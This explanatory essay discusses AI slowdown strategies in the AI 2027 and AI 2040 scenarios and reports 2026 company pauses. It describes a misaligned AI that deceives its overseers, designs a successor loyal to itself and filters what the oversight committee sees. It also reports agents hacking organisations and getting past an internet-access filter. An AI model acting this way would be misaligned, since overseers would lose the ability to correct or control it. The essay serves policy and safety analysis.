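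OpenBrain does not stop at Safer-3 either. Safer-3 is a top-expert-dominating AI, meaning it is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It gives the president several strategies, including a deal with China. It is unsure whether people could control its successors, and thinks more time would reduce the risk. The president decides to try to defeat China instead. By April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some people in the project beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues.

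In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so the slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months. One of the story's most disputed assumptions is that a few months of work with systems like Safer-1 is enough to solve alignment.

### What makes the slowdown affordable

OpenBrain can spend October building a weaker model because its strongest rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By December, DeepCent's systems are about as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent catches up faster than the six months Scher and colleagues estimate, partly because China stole Agent-2 earlier in the year.

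OpenBrain gets a second advantage in November, when the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The act lets the American government direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for DeepCent. Today a gifted human team can sometimes make up for a shortage of chips by inventing better methods, but computing power matters more at this stage of the story because AIs do all the research on both sides.

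The takeover also removes American competitors who could have kept going while OpenBrain rebuilt. It depends on the cooperation of their leaders, who accept token payments for the computing power, bring no lawsuits and receive places in the new organisation. According to the scenario, the president would face enormous political and legal trouble if they resisted.

Even with five times as much computing power, OpenBrain regains only a modest lead. In February, Safer-3's multiplier is 200, and DeepCent's system has reached 150. By then, American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them are slowing the Chinese project by about 40%. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it cannot stop to investigate without falling further behind. It chooses a quick fix that everyone present thinks will work, but the fix fails.

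OpenBrain slows down alone, without a treaty, for as long as its advantages last. In December, diplomats discuss pausing development, merging the two projects and creating an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced that the other could not cheat, and neither wants to appear to give in, so they do nothing. America and China don't agree on a treaty until July 2028, when both have superhuman AI and the AIs design it.

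### The same committee, two votes apart

In the race ending, the committee sees the same evidence and votes 6–4 to continue. Two members switching their votes would lead to the other ending.

OpenBrain then makes some quick changes to Agent-4's instructions and training, and the warning signs go away. Its leaders think the changes worked, but Agent-4 has only become more careful. It designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. *AI 2027* suggests that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

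China wants a mutual slowdown in both endings but never gets one. In the race ending, its leader offers large concessions in November, after Chinese safety researchers frighten him with evidence about misaligned AI. DeepCent is then three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning. A larger lead would have let America pause for longer, but it would also have given American leaders less reason to want a pause.

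### An ending the writers do not recommend

*AI 2027* explains in accompanying notes that its slowdown ending is not advice. The writers wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Then they went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave people in control from there. They had to start with the problems that already existed at that point, including a misaligned Agent-4, a close rival and a small group holding most of the power. Someone planning a slowdown in advance would not have to accept that starting point.

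The writers think slowing down was a better choice than racing, but they do not endorse many of the steps that follow, and they say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. When they published it in April 2025, they thought many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something similar. They qualified this in a footnote, saying that, judging from private conversations, most people at the leading companies did not expect to have to slow down at all.

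### How much luck the ending needs

Filan asked Lifland whether humanity gets luckier than it should expect at several points in the good ending, and Lifland agreed. Many of these points are easy to find.

For the slowdown to happen, OpenBrain first has to catch Agent-4. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that a real company would not, since Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman at building and testing AI. Someone then has to leak the memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to take the warning seriously. The committee might easily prefer the chief executive's plan to supervise Agent-4 more closely, because that is a familiar way to handle an untrustworthy employee.

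The slowdown also requires Agent-4 to let OpenBrain remove it, although it runs the company's security and could foresee that the committee might turn against it. In the scenario, Agent-4 has not tried to escape from its data centres because people would probably notice eventually. AI 2027 acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong. A misaligned AI might find it hard to build a successor that shares its aims, which would make waiting less attractive. It might also expect a company in a race to respond to an escape with hasty and ineffective measures.

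The repair depends on Safer-1's written thoughts reflecting its actual reasoning. Its developers avoid training those thoughts directly, but they keep the training methods that produce reassuring thoughts and discard the others. After enough rounds, they might end up with a model that is good at sounding safe. It is also hard to tell whether Safer-4 is safe, because AIs have written most of the argument that it is, and if that argument is wrong, the researchers will find out too late.

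Then the people in charge have to behave well. Some members of the enlarged Oversight Committee fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. The committee reduces this danger by letting all its members see one another's conversations with the AIs, and Safer-1's readable reasoning makes it harder to give an AI a secret loyalty. But according to AI 2027, the committee could plausibly either give up its power or keep it for good. Meanwhile, China considers going to war but does not.

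A story that needs many things to go right is unlikely even when each of them is probable. Six independent steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only about 26% of the time. Any detailed story is improbable, including the race ending. But the race ending could still end badly if most of its details were different, while the slowdown ending needs most of its steps to work. Lifland thinks that once everyone relies on misaligned AIs to run everything, disaster could happen in many ways, and the story describes one of them.

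The calculation is still too harsh. If one warning sign had failed, another might have turned up later. The steps are also not independent, since a government frightened enough to slow down is more likely to take the next precaution. AI 2027 makes a pessimistic technical assumption too. In its story, companies have given up readable reasoning by 2027 because unreadable reasoning works better. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily. OpenBrain might then have caught the problem sooner and had less capability to give up.

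Their assumption about competition is more favourable to a slowdown. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind when the story begins. Lifland told Filan that a closer race could increase the pressure to keep going. A closer race would also make the November takeover harder, since the president would be asking companies nearly level with OpenBrain to hand over their computing power, and they would have more to lose than companies that had already fallen behind.

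Lifland told Filan that all the writers would agree that OpenBrain could not be very confident of success in this ending. It had too little room for error, and the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability when AI does the research that improves AI, was still uncomfortably fast. The writers kept the ending partly because a single ending might have made them look surer of disaster than they were. Their sturdier versions failed because a longer slowdown needed governments to behave in ways that seemed unrealistic. They returned to the longer slowdown in *AI 2040*.

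## Climbing under a ceiling and holding at top-expert level

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, one company slows down for a few months. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments slow every company down for about ten years and allow superintelligence only once they trust existing AIs.

The AI Futures Project has kept revising the scenario since its release in July 2026. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a consultancy's guide, mentions corrections from as late as 23 September. The stages and dates below come from descriptions of the July version by its writers and early readers, which sometimes disagree. For example, Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the American government starts paying everyone a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year in 2033, while another early reader gives $45,000 for 2032.

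The accounts also differ on how long the hold lasts, which matters more. Alexander writes that AIs at top-expert level would have about ten years to work on alignment. Lifland writes that superintelligence comes five years after those AIs arrive and ten years after the deal. The scenario's dates fit Lifland's account, since the hold begins around 2035 and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

| Stage | Date | Capability level | What stops or has a limit | What keeps growing |
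|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | From 2029, for about a year | The best systems in use when the deal takes effect | New training runs | Use of existing systems, products, safety research |
| Climb | Early 2030s to about 2035 | Rising under a joint ceiling | Better algorithms; chip and robot production above a cap | Computing power, the economy |
| Hold | About 2035 to 2040 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Capability | The number of AIs, alignment research, the economy |
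| Handover | About 2040 | Top-expert level, with alignment that people trust | Sole human control of nuclear weapons and similar powers | Research on aligning superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | 2040 in the story, later if the AIs advise it | Superintelligence | No fixed limit | Capability |

### The deal and the first pause

In the scenario, the winner of the 2028 presidential election puts the plan into effect in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. By then, a series of shocks has frightened American officials. Alexander compares these to the alarm in 2026 over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew a response from the White House. Officials conclude that they cannot control events while everyone is racing, but their analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America paused alone. The president therefore offers China a joint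 system of regulation.

Alexander thinks China's leaders could plausibly accept, because they share the American worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is in much the same position and offers a deal, but the Americans refuse.

Mowshowitz reports an objection from two commentators, who think China would accept equality with America but not a deal that preserved an American lead. One of them adds that America would insist on keeping its lead. A shared ceiling would give China that equality. It would be harder to persuade an American government to give up an advantage that grows with every generation of chips, and the scenario simply assumes that it would agree.

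In *AI 2040*, the two governments act before they have designed the whole system. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in favour of the plan, describes a crude stopgap that governments put together in a rush and later develop into something sturdier. During this stopgap, which is the first pause, companies stop dangerous new training runs but keep running their existing systems, selling products and doing safety research, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

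At this stage inspectors have the fairly simple job of confirming that a data centre is only running finished models and not training new ones. Meanwhile negotiators work out the rules for the next stage, and engineers finish equipment that can show each government what the other's data centres are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

Both governments also have to find the chips. New ones are easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators can trace many of the rest through the sellers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips with these methods. They would move the chips to licensed sites that the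 other side's auditors could inspect.

The scenario fixes the date of the first pause, but the capability level at that point depends on how fast AI improves before then, and the writers' forecasts have changed considerably since July. They now think top-expert-dominating AI is about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. If it does, companies would already be at or past the level where the plan calls for holding by the time a deal took effect in 2029. Governments would have to act a year or two earlier than in the scenario to leave any room for a climb.

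### The shared ceiling

Training resumes in the early 2030s. The two governments set an upper limit on capability and raise it together at the same rate, so neither country's companies can pull ahead. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still train and sell the models, but in the monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use them. Other countries join as observers with little say over the rules. In return, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

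The plan deliberately keeps many companies in business. Axios lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main measures, whereas the president in *AI 2027* concentrates power in OpenBrain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the plan's arrangement would last, arguing that a government that believed superintelligence was near would be unlikely to leave it in private hands and could use the Defense Production Act to take over. A takeover need not change the ceiling, but it would leave fewer independent developers to notice one another's mistakes.

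The countries in the deal, which the scenario calls the Consortium, need to know what research is under way before they decide how far to raise the limit. Under the plan's "total research transparency", AI companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. If one country dislikes something a company is doing, it can raise the matter and perhaps get the practice banned. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way the countries decide what to regulate.

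Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan also bans rapid intelligence explosions, so that progress stays near its historical pace. Companies may use AI in their research, but they may not let it raise capabilities several levels in a few months. The climb takes about five years in the scenario and would take roughly one without the deal.

### Growing by computing power

Most of the climb in *AI 2040* comes from computing power, which keeps growing quickly while governments try to hold better algorithms back.

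The Consortium caps growth in the production of computing power and robots at fourfold a year. In 2032, the American limits are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies trade permits under the cap, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Governments also restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as limiting growth to one doubling a year.

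Algorithms are harder to cap because ideas take up no space and use no electricity. The plan is therefore meant to weaken the motive for finding new ones. At present, a company that discovers a better training method can keep it secret and stay ahead of its rivals for a while. If it has to publish the method, everyone gets it at once, so the company has less reason to spend money looking for new ones. The Consortium can also ban methods it considers too dangerous.

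The plan still keeps the weights of frontier models secret. A hidden project that obtained a strong model's weights could use the model to improve itself, perhaps very quickly. Companies can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove that training. The writers worry especially about terrorists using an open model to design biological weapons.

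Readers have found weaknesses in this policy. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a company would still gain something from being first with a new method, even if it had to publish it. The commenter also worries that people could use published methods to make open models already in circulation much more capable. Another points out that nobody could undo the policy, because published algorithms cannot be made secret again.

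Small laboratories might also find a much more efficient way to train AI that needs few chips. One sceptic thinks this is likely and says the plan does nothing to prevent it. A defender calls that an overstatement, given the plan's other limits on research. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's review, one of the modellers says that sudden improvements that need far less computing power than the leading companies use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. The modeller would worry more if someone could show that Plan A would increase the effort put into finding one.

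Plan A might do that in its later years. By 2035 there would be a great many AIs as good as the best human scientists, and people who could not get enough chips for large training runs would have a strong reason to have those AIs work on small runs. The plan relies on monitors to notice when somebody uses a legal AI for forbidden research. The past record is therefore better evidence for the climb, when most researchers are still human, than for the hold.

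A good reason to prefer chips anyway is that a chip in a monitored data centre helps only the people with access to it, while a published algorithm also helps a hidden project. A hidden project with a few thousand stolen chips would improve along with legal AI if legal AI improved mainly through algorithms, but would fall further behind each year if it improved mainly through computing power.

The writers admit that building so many data centres has drawbacks. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, argues in a supplement that this makes sense only if climbing quickly brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres are doing, and both governments can reliably destroy the computing power if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the stockpile of chips and banned algorithms would make a collapse more dangerous.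 The AI Futures Project itself says that limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

### What changes during the hold

AIs reach top-expert level around 2035. The Consortium then stops raising the ceiling, although companies may still replace their models with safer ones.

Most other things keep changing during the five-year hold. If the number of AIs kept doubling once a year, it would grow 32-fold over that time, or about 1,000-fold with two doublings a year. An AI in 2040 would be no smarter than one in 2035, but far more of them would be available for research and other work. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

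American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. In the AI Futures Project's model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average. One sympathetic reader guesses 30–60% a year for American growth. Mowshowitz also thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic, but says the plan could work with much less growth. Growth matters politically because it pays for the dividend. Alexander has the dividend rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for very rapid falls in prices. If it were much smaller, voters without jobs might be less patient with a slow plan.

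A hold near today's level would also let companies run more copies of existing AIs, but people would still need to direct much of their work. AIs at top-expert level would mostly not need that direction.

### Why top-expert level

Alexander gives two main reasons for stopping where the plan does. The first is that these AIs would still resemble today's. Current methods for making AI behave well are imperfect, but people can still get useful work from the AIs trained with them. He expects alignment to get harder as AIs become more capable, because they will act more independently and be better at keeping a deception consistent. They will also face more situations unlike those in their training, and will be clever enough to draw strange lessons from that training. An AI at top-expert level would have these problems to some degree, but perhaps not enough to work against people all the time.

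Companies would also have less reason to abandon methods that help people check on AIs, as OpenBrain does when it gives up readable reasoning. If both countries have the same ceiling, a company gains little from a more efficient AI whose thoughts people can't read.

His second reason is that AIs at this level could do the alignment work. People would use the first ones to find ways to make AIs trustworthy enough to do honest research, then set enormous numbers of them to work on aligning superintelligence. Weaker systems could contribute less. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone would probably not solve alignment in ten years, which is a reason to keep advancing AI at least until it can do what the best human researchers do.

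If the AIs plot against their makers, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, the plan relies mainly on containing them. Its writers think people could still contain AIs at top-expert level.

Some of these reasons favor a higher ceiling and others a lower one, and the writers settle on the highest level at which they still expect containment to work. That leaves little margin for error. If regulators set the ceiling slightly too high, or a company trains a model that is more capable than its tests suggest, AI could pass the level at which containment works. The two levels are only two months apart on the default trajectory, so there might not be much time to correct the mistake.

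A critic of the plan also thinks that holding at top-expert level would make a deal weaker, because negotiators agree more easily on a boundary that stands out. The critic thinks the plan goes past a natural one, today's level, which requires only a list of existing systems and no forecast. Whether a system is "as good as the best experts at almost everything" is a judgement, and American and Chinese officials could disagree about it for months while companies waited.

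But today's level is an obvious boundary for only a short time. If governments negotiated for a year while companies kept working, that boundary would have moved by the time they signed. A ceiling that the parties can raise or lower depends less on when they sign, which helps when nobody knows how long the talks will take.

### Why not go slower

If a longer delay allows more safety research, the governments could spend 30 years on the climb instead of five. Alexander explains that the writers rejected the longer climb because they think delay has its own dangers.

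The largest risk is that the deal might fall apart. Arms control treaties are the closest precedent. The START nuclear treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. The modelling gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades badly before 2040.

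A deal as durable as START would give the world 30 years, but one as fragile as the Iran nuclear deal would fail before companies had climbed far in capability, so most of the planned alignment research would never happen. The plan's ten years is a compromise between these cases.

A second danger comes from the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. The writers assume that China hides as much as it can and uses the chips to train military AI as fast as possible, and they calculate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One of the modellers, commenting under Mowshowitz's review, adds that even a competent hidden programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, and puts its chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. A 30-year plan would give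 the project three times as long.

Alexander also worries that an AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today might one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Inspectors could then no longer find every group able to build a dangerous system. If the computation needed kept falling at its recent rate of about threefold a year, training the same AI would take about 60,000 times fewer operations after ten years. Plan A's limits on algorithms should slow this down considerably, but Alexander thinks stopping it completely could require authoritarian measures or a much slower economy. He thinks these considerations would become pressing within a few decades.

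Alexander's last reason, which does not appear in the scenario's main text, is that advanced AI might help with other dangers this century, so each year of delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing fertility and mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from other causes. Suppose other causes carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Ten more years of waiting would add about one percentage point of risk, and would be worth it if the extra research cut the risk from AI by more than that. With numbers like these, people who think AI is very dangerous should be willing to wait a long time. Alexander agrees that this consideration alone would allow a somewhat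 slower plan than the others, lasting decades but not centuries.

The main reasons for a ten-year schedule are therefore that the deal might collapse and that there might be hidden projects. Someone who expected the deal to be stable and inspectors to find nearly everything could accept Plan A's general approach and still want to take much longer. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan as written, says a slower schedule would be better if achievable.

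### Leaving the hold

In the scenario, the hold ends once several advances have made people very confident that their AIs are aligned. In 2033, companies come under pressure to train AIs that seek the truth. By 2037, lie detectors work reliably on both people and AIs. By 2038, developers have a standard procedure for training an AI to be honest, and they can write goals directly into an AI's weights instead of hoping that training produces them.

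A reader who broadly supports the plan gives the lie detectors about a 70% chance of being reliable in time, but points out that they would not catch an AI that wrongly believed it shared human goals, because it would be telling the truth as it saw it. In Alexander's best case, researchers replace today's improvised systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible (willing to let people correct it).

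People also have to decide what the AIs should be aligned to, such as their government's orders, the wishes of humanity as a whole, or moral truths the AIs look for on their own. Alexander describes this stage as probably ending with each country choosing its AIs' values or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, while the AIs bargain over any conflicts.

One of the writers concedes, in a reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that it may be very hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy to help with such questions, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. Plan A relies mainly on time, since many people would have access to AIs of roughly human ability for many years and would hopefully make progress. On the scenario's dates, the hold lasts about five years, and weaker AIs would be available during the climb.

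In the scenario, people are confident enough by about 2040 to give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Human leaders keep making day-to-day policy, but aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. He expects this to remove the dangers of delay, which came from people breaking the deal, cheating on it or starting wars.

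Building superintelligence is a separate decision with a stricter condition. The AIs would first have to find an alignment method that was sure to work on much more capable AIs, since one that works on top-expert AIs might fail on them. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says the writers did this only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100, people should wait.

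The title has probably led many readers to treat 2040 as the plan's deadline. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique the drafts, recommended removing the dates and would have preferred a slower handover. According to Mowshowitz, the writers would also prefer a slower one. They kept the dates, and Mowshowitz thinks they were right, because critics would have called a scenario without dates too vague to assess.

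The first of these two decisions affects the length of the hold more than the second. The writers are willing to wait for superintelligence once trustworthy AIs are in charge of the most dangerous powers, but until then they think each additional year risks the deal failing. That gives people a reason to declare the AIs trustworthy early. AIs would also have done most of the research behind that judgement, as they do for Safer-4 in *AI 2027*, although here people have years to check it instead of weeks. If the judgement were wrong, the AIs would already control the nuclear weapons.

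## Slowing only as far as a lead or an incident allows

Under Plan A, governments choose a capability level in advance and use a treaty to keep everyone there. Without a treaty, a government or company that slows down will eventually be overtaken, so how long it can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. It slows down at whatever level its systems have reached when someone decides to do so or an accident forces the decision. *AI 2040* sketches three such courses, Plans B, C and D, and AI companies made several such decisions in 2026.

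### Plans B, C and D

*AI 2040* sorts its five plans by speed, with Plan D the fastest and Plan S the slowest, as Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026.

Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", is the race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under it, companies would put AIs in charge of the data centres to do research by themselves, and would work with the government to put AIs in charge of weapons and robot factories, for fear that China would do it first. Until recently, he says, this was basically what the companies said they would do.

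Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States still races China but adds some regulation, keeping the total delay small enough to stay ahead. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, which leaves room for a delay of a few months at most. The lead therefore limits how strict the rules can be, however dangerous the AIs are at the time. Mowshowitz describes Plan C as roughly the story of *AI 2027* with a bit more awareness. In that scenario, OpenBrain's lead was only two months.

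Plan B adds an effort to slow China down against its will. A moderate version would rely on very strict export controls, a stronger one on cyberattacks against Chinese AI projects, and the most extreme on military strikes. Each month of Chinese delay gives American companies another month they can spend on safety, but China may retaliate.

A president could choose any of these plans at the outset or fall back on one after talks failed. In *AI 2040*'s short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. Like the sketch of Plan S, these scenarios have no definite outcome, as their writer says in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. They are therefore weak evidence about how a race with a short delay would end.

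The letters have also changed meaning. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used them in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, to sort plans by how much political will they have. The AI Futures Project used a similar scheme internally. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that "burn the lead" was then another name for Plan B. Under Plan B, the American government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AIs that people could still control, and use the lead to have them do alignment research. It would cooperate with willing AI projects and sabotage the others. Plan C was a race among companies with little government involvement, in which the leader cared somewhat about alignment. In Plan D the leader did not care, and only a handful of its employees worked on misalignment risk.

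"Burning the lead" in that earlier sense meant a year or more with government backing. In *AI 2040* it means a few months, and the government itself can impose the delay.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time bought | Level at which the time is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | An American government prepared to act against China | At least a year in Marsh's version | The most capable AI that people can still control |
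| C | The leading company, or a government that will regulate but not fight | A few months | AI that can take over AI research and safety work, in Greenblatt's version with Larsen |
| D | A few employees | Almost none | Wherever the race happens to be |

Marsh thinks Plan B is dangerous mainly because nobody knows how to end it. America could use its AIs to gain a decisive advantage and impose its will on everyone else. It could also hand control to AIs that might be misaligned, perhaps to gain that advantage sooner. China might see either of these coming and escalate, possibly to world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. A stronger American position might push China towards a deal, though it could also make Americans less interested in one.

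### The case for spending a short lead late

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe in more detail what a company should do in Plan C. Their roadmap is a supplement to *AI 2040* that they call a very rough draft, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is an outsider's summary of it. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and will accept a delay of several months for safety. Even so, they think a takeover by misaligned AIs is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the one they describe.

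The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive. After that, AIs are capable enough for deliberate deception to be a serious worry, and also very useful for safety work. If the Anthropic staff who told METR that they were about 12 times as productive are right, this point has already passed, but self-reports of this kind are often too high.

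In the second phase, the company keeps making its AIs more capable under close supervision. It pauses only when the AIs could, with further training, run AI development themselves, including safety research on their successors. This is at or above the superhuman AI researcher level, because the AIs must also be good at conceptual safety work that is hard to check. If they were unusually bad at that work, the company would pause only once AI was already speeding up research enormously.

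The company uses most of its lead for this pause, during which it makes the AIs trustworthy and better at safety research. It then hands over to the AIs, which do virtually all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. The company has to keep some of its lead for after the handover, because the AIs will also need time to proceed safely.

The main reason to wait before slowing down is that AI helpers improve. If they made safety researchers three times as productive at one capability level and ten times as productive at a later one, a three-month pause would yield nine months of work at the first level and 30 at the second. Researchers who waited could also study systems more like the ones they are worried about. And since Greenblatt and Larsen expect the danger to be much greater after the threshold than before it, an early pause would use up scarce time while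 the danger is lower.

They admit that this is a gamble, since climbing all the way to the threshold before pausing probably carries a substantial risk of takeover along the way. They accept that risk because they think having more time for the handover reduces the total risk by more than the climb adds.

Their plan also depends on one long pause being enough, and Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be. A clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't just test a system, fix what they find and move on. He expects several points on the way to superintelligence where a company would have to stop, reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. Some safety measures also take time or computing power whenever a company uses them. A company that paused for each emergency might have little of its lead left when it reached the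 threshold, but it couldn't pause for any of them if it saved its whole lead until then.

### The case for spending it early

Greenblatt and Larsen describe conditions that would favour slowing down earlier. If supervision stopped working before the threshold, the company would have to consider pausing at the last level it could control. If its lead were unusually large, it could pause early and still have time left, though they think this is unlikely in Plan C.

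Their remaining condition concerns copying. A rival can steal a model's weights or the algorithms behind it, or train its own system on a better one's answers, which is called distillation. If China's progress depended mostly on such copying, American companies that slowed down would slow China as well, and would lose almost none of their lead by slowing early. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies might then move as fast as China would by default. The companies might never fully pause, but they would get more total time.

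This condition may already hold to some degree. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer than its six-month lead suggests. But it would gain less from this policy if China could keep up using its own algorithms and chips, and nobody will know how well China can do that until American models stop improving.

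A company might also have reason to go beyond the threshold without handing over if it could reliably control smarter AIs and get more useful research from them. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it would get more, because people would have to check the research and could not keep up. In Plan D, a safety team has no power to slow the company down and might have to put off its basic research until more capable AIs can do it faster.

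A company could also stop without having a lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers an imaginary company called Magma, which might automate its own researchers, join a long coordinated pause, or let itself be overtaken. Greenblatt and Larsen think letting itself be overtaken could make sense. Magma would put all its resources into safety, share the results with whoever was ahead, and show governments that it meant its warnings. But its rivals might ignore the results, and its chief executive would probably refuse to let the company fall behind.

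### Setting the pace in one country

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that America could adopt without waiting for China. The team wrote these tentative proposals in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The think tank IFP later put the number of signatures above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, which Kokotajlo took as an encouraging sign that they did not want Plan D.

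The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the team thinks the government could impose today with little preparation. A longer-lasting rule might make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The team's main objection is that a fixed share gains most of its extra time at low capability levels, when AIs are less helpful and less dangerous.

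Another rule would let companies use AI in their research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. Compared with fixed shares of computing power, this would allow faster progress at low capability levels and force slower progress at high ones, because an old model is a bigger handicap when AI is improving quickly. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect on the pace of research.

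The team's ideal is a legal limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe. In its example, going at full speed from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. With three companies, the 40% works out to roughly 1% a month each, and three independent risks of that size do compound to about 40% after 17 months.

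Those numbers are invented, but they show how much difference a lead might make. The limit would be based on what America could achieve alone, and the government would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would give a company a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to shape its successor. But the scheme would depend on the assessors, whom the companies would press for lower estimates. The team also recognises that assessments of near-term risk could miss the main reason to spend time at lower capability levels, which is the danger of rivals copying a strong model.

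### What companies did in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February, before the year's main incidents, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in Plan C, the decision to pause depends on the competition instead of a capability level.

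The pauses that followed had more immediate causes. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Both pauses ended, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers.

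Anthropic's pause was narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. Training could continue on other tasks, and Anthropic still finished its three unreleased models by October.

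OpenAI's September pause went further. The company attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. A week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

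OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The second-hand report of a model called Astra 6.2 in November may mean that training resumed, although the model could have been trained before the pause.

All these pauses came well before the capability level at which Greenblatt and Larsen would use a lead to slow down. OpenAI had only reached the research-intern stage. The agents' behavior or hacking ability triggered the pauses, not their research ability. Such triggers can occur at almost any level, because an agent doesn't need great research ability to break out of a test.

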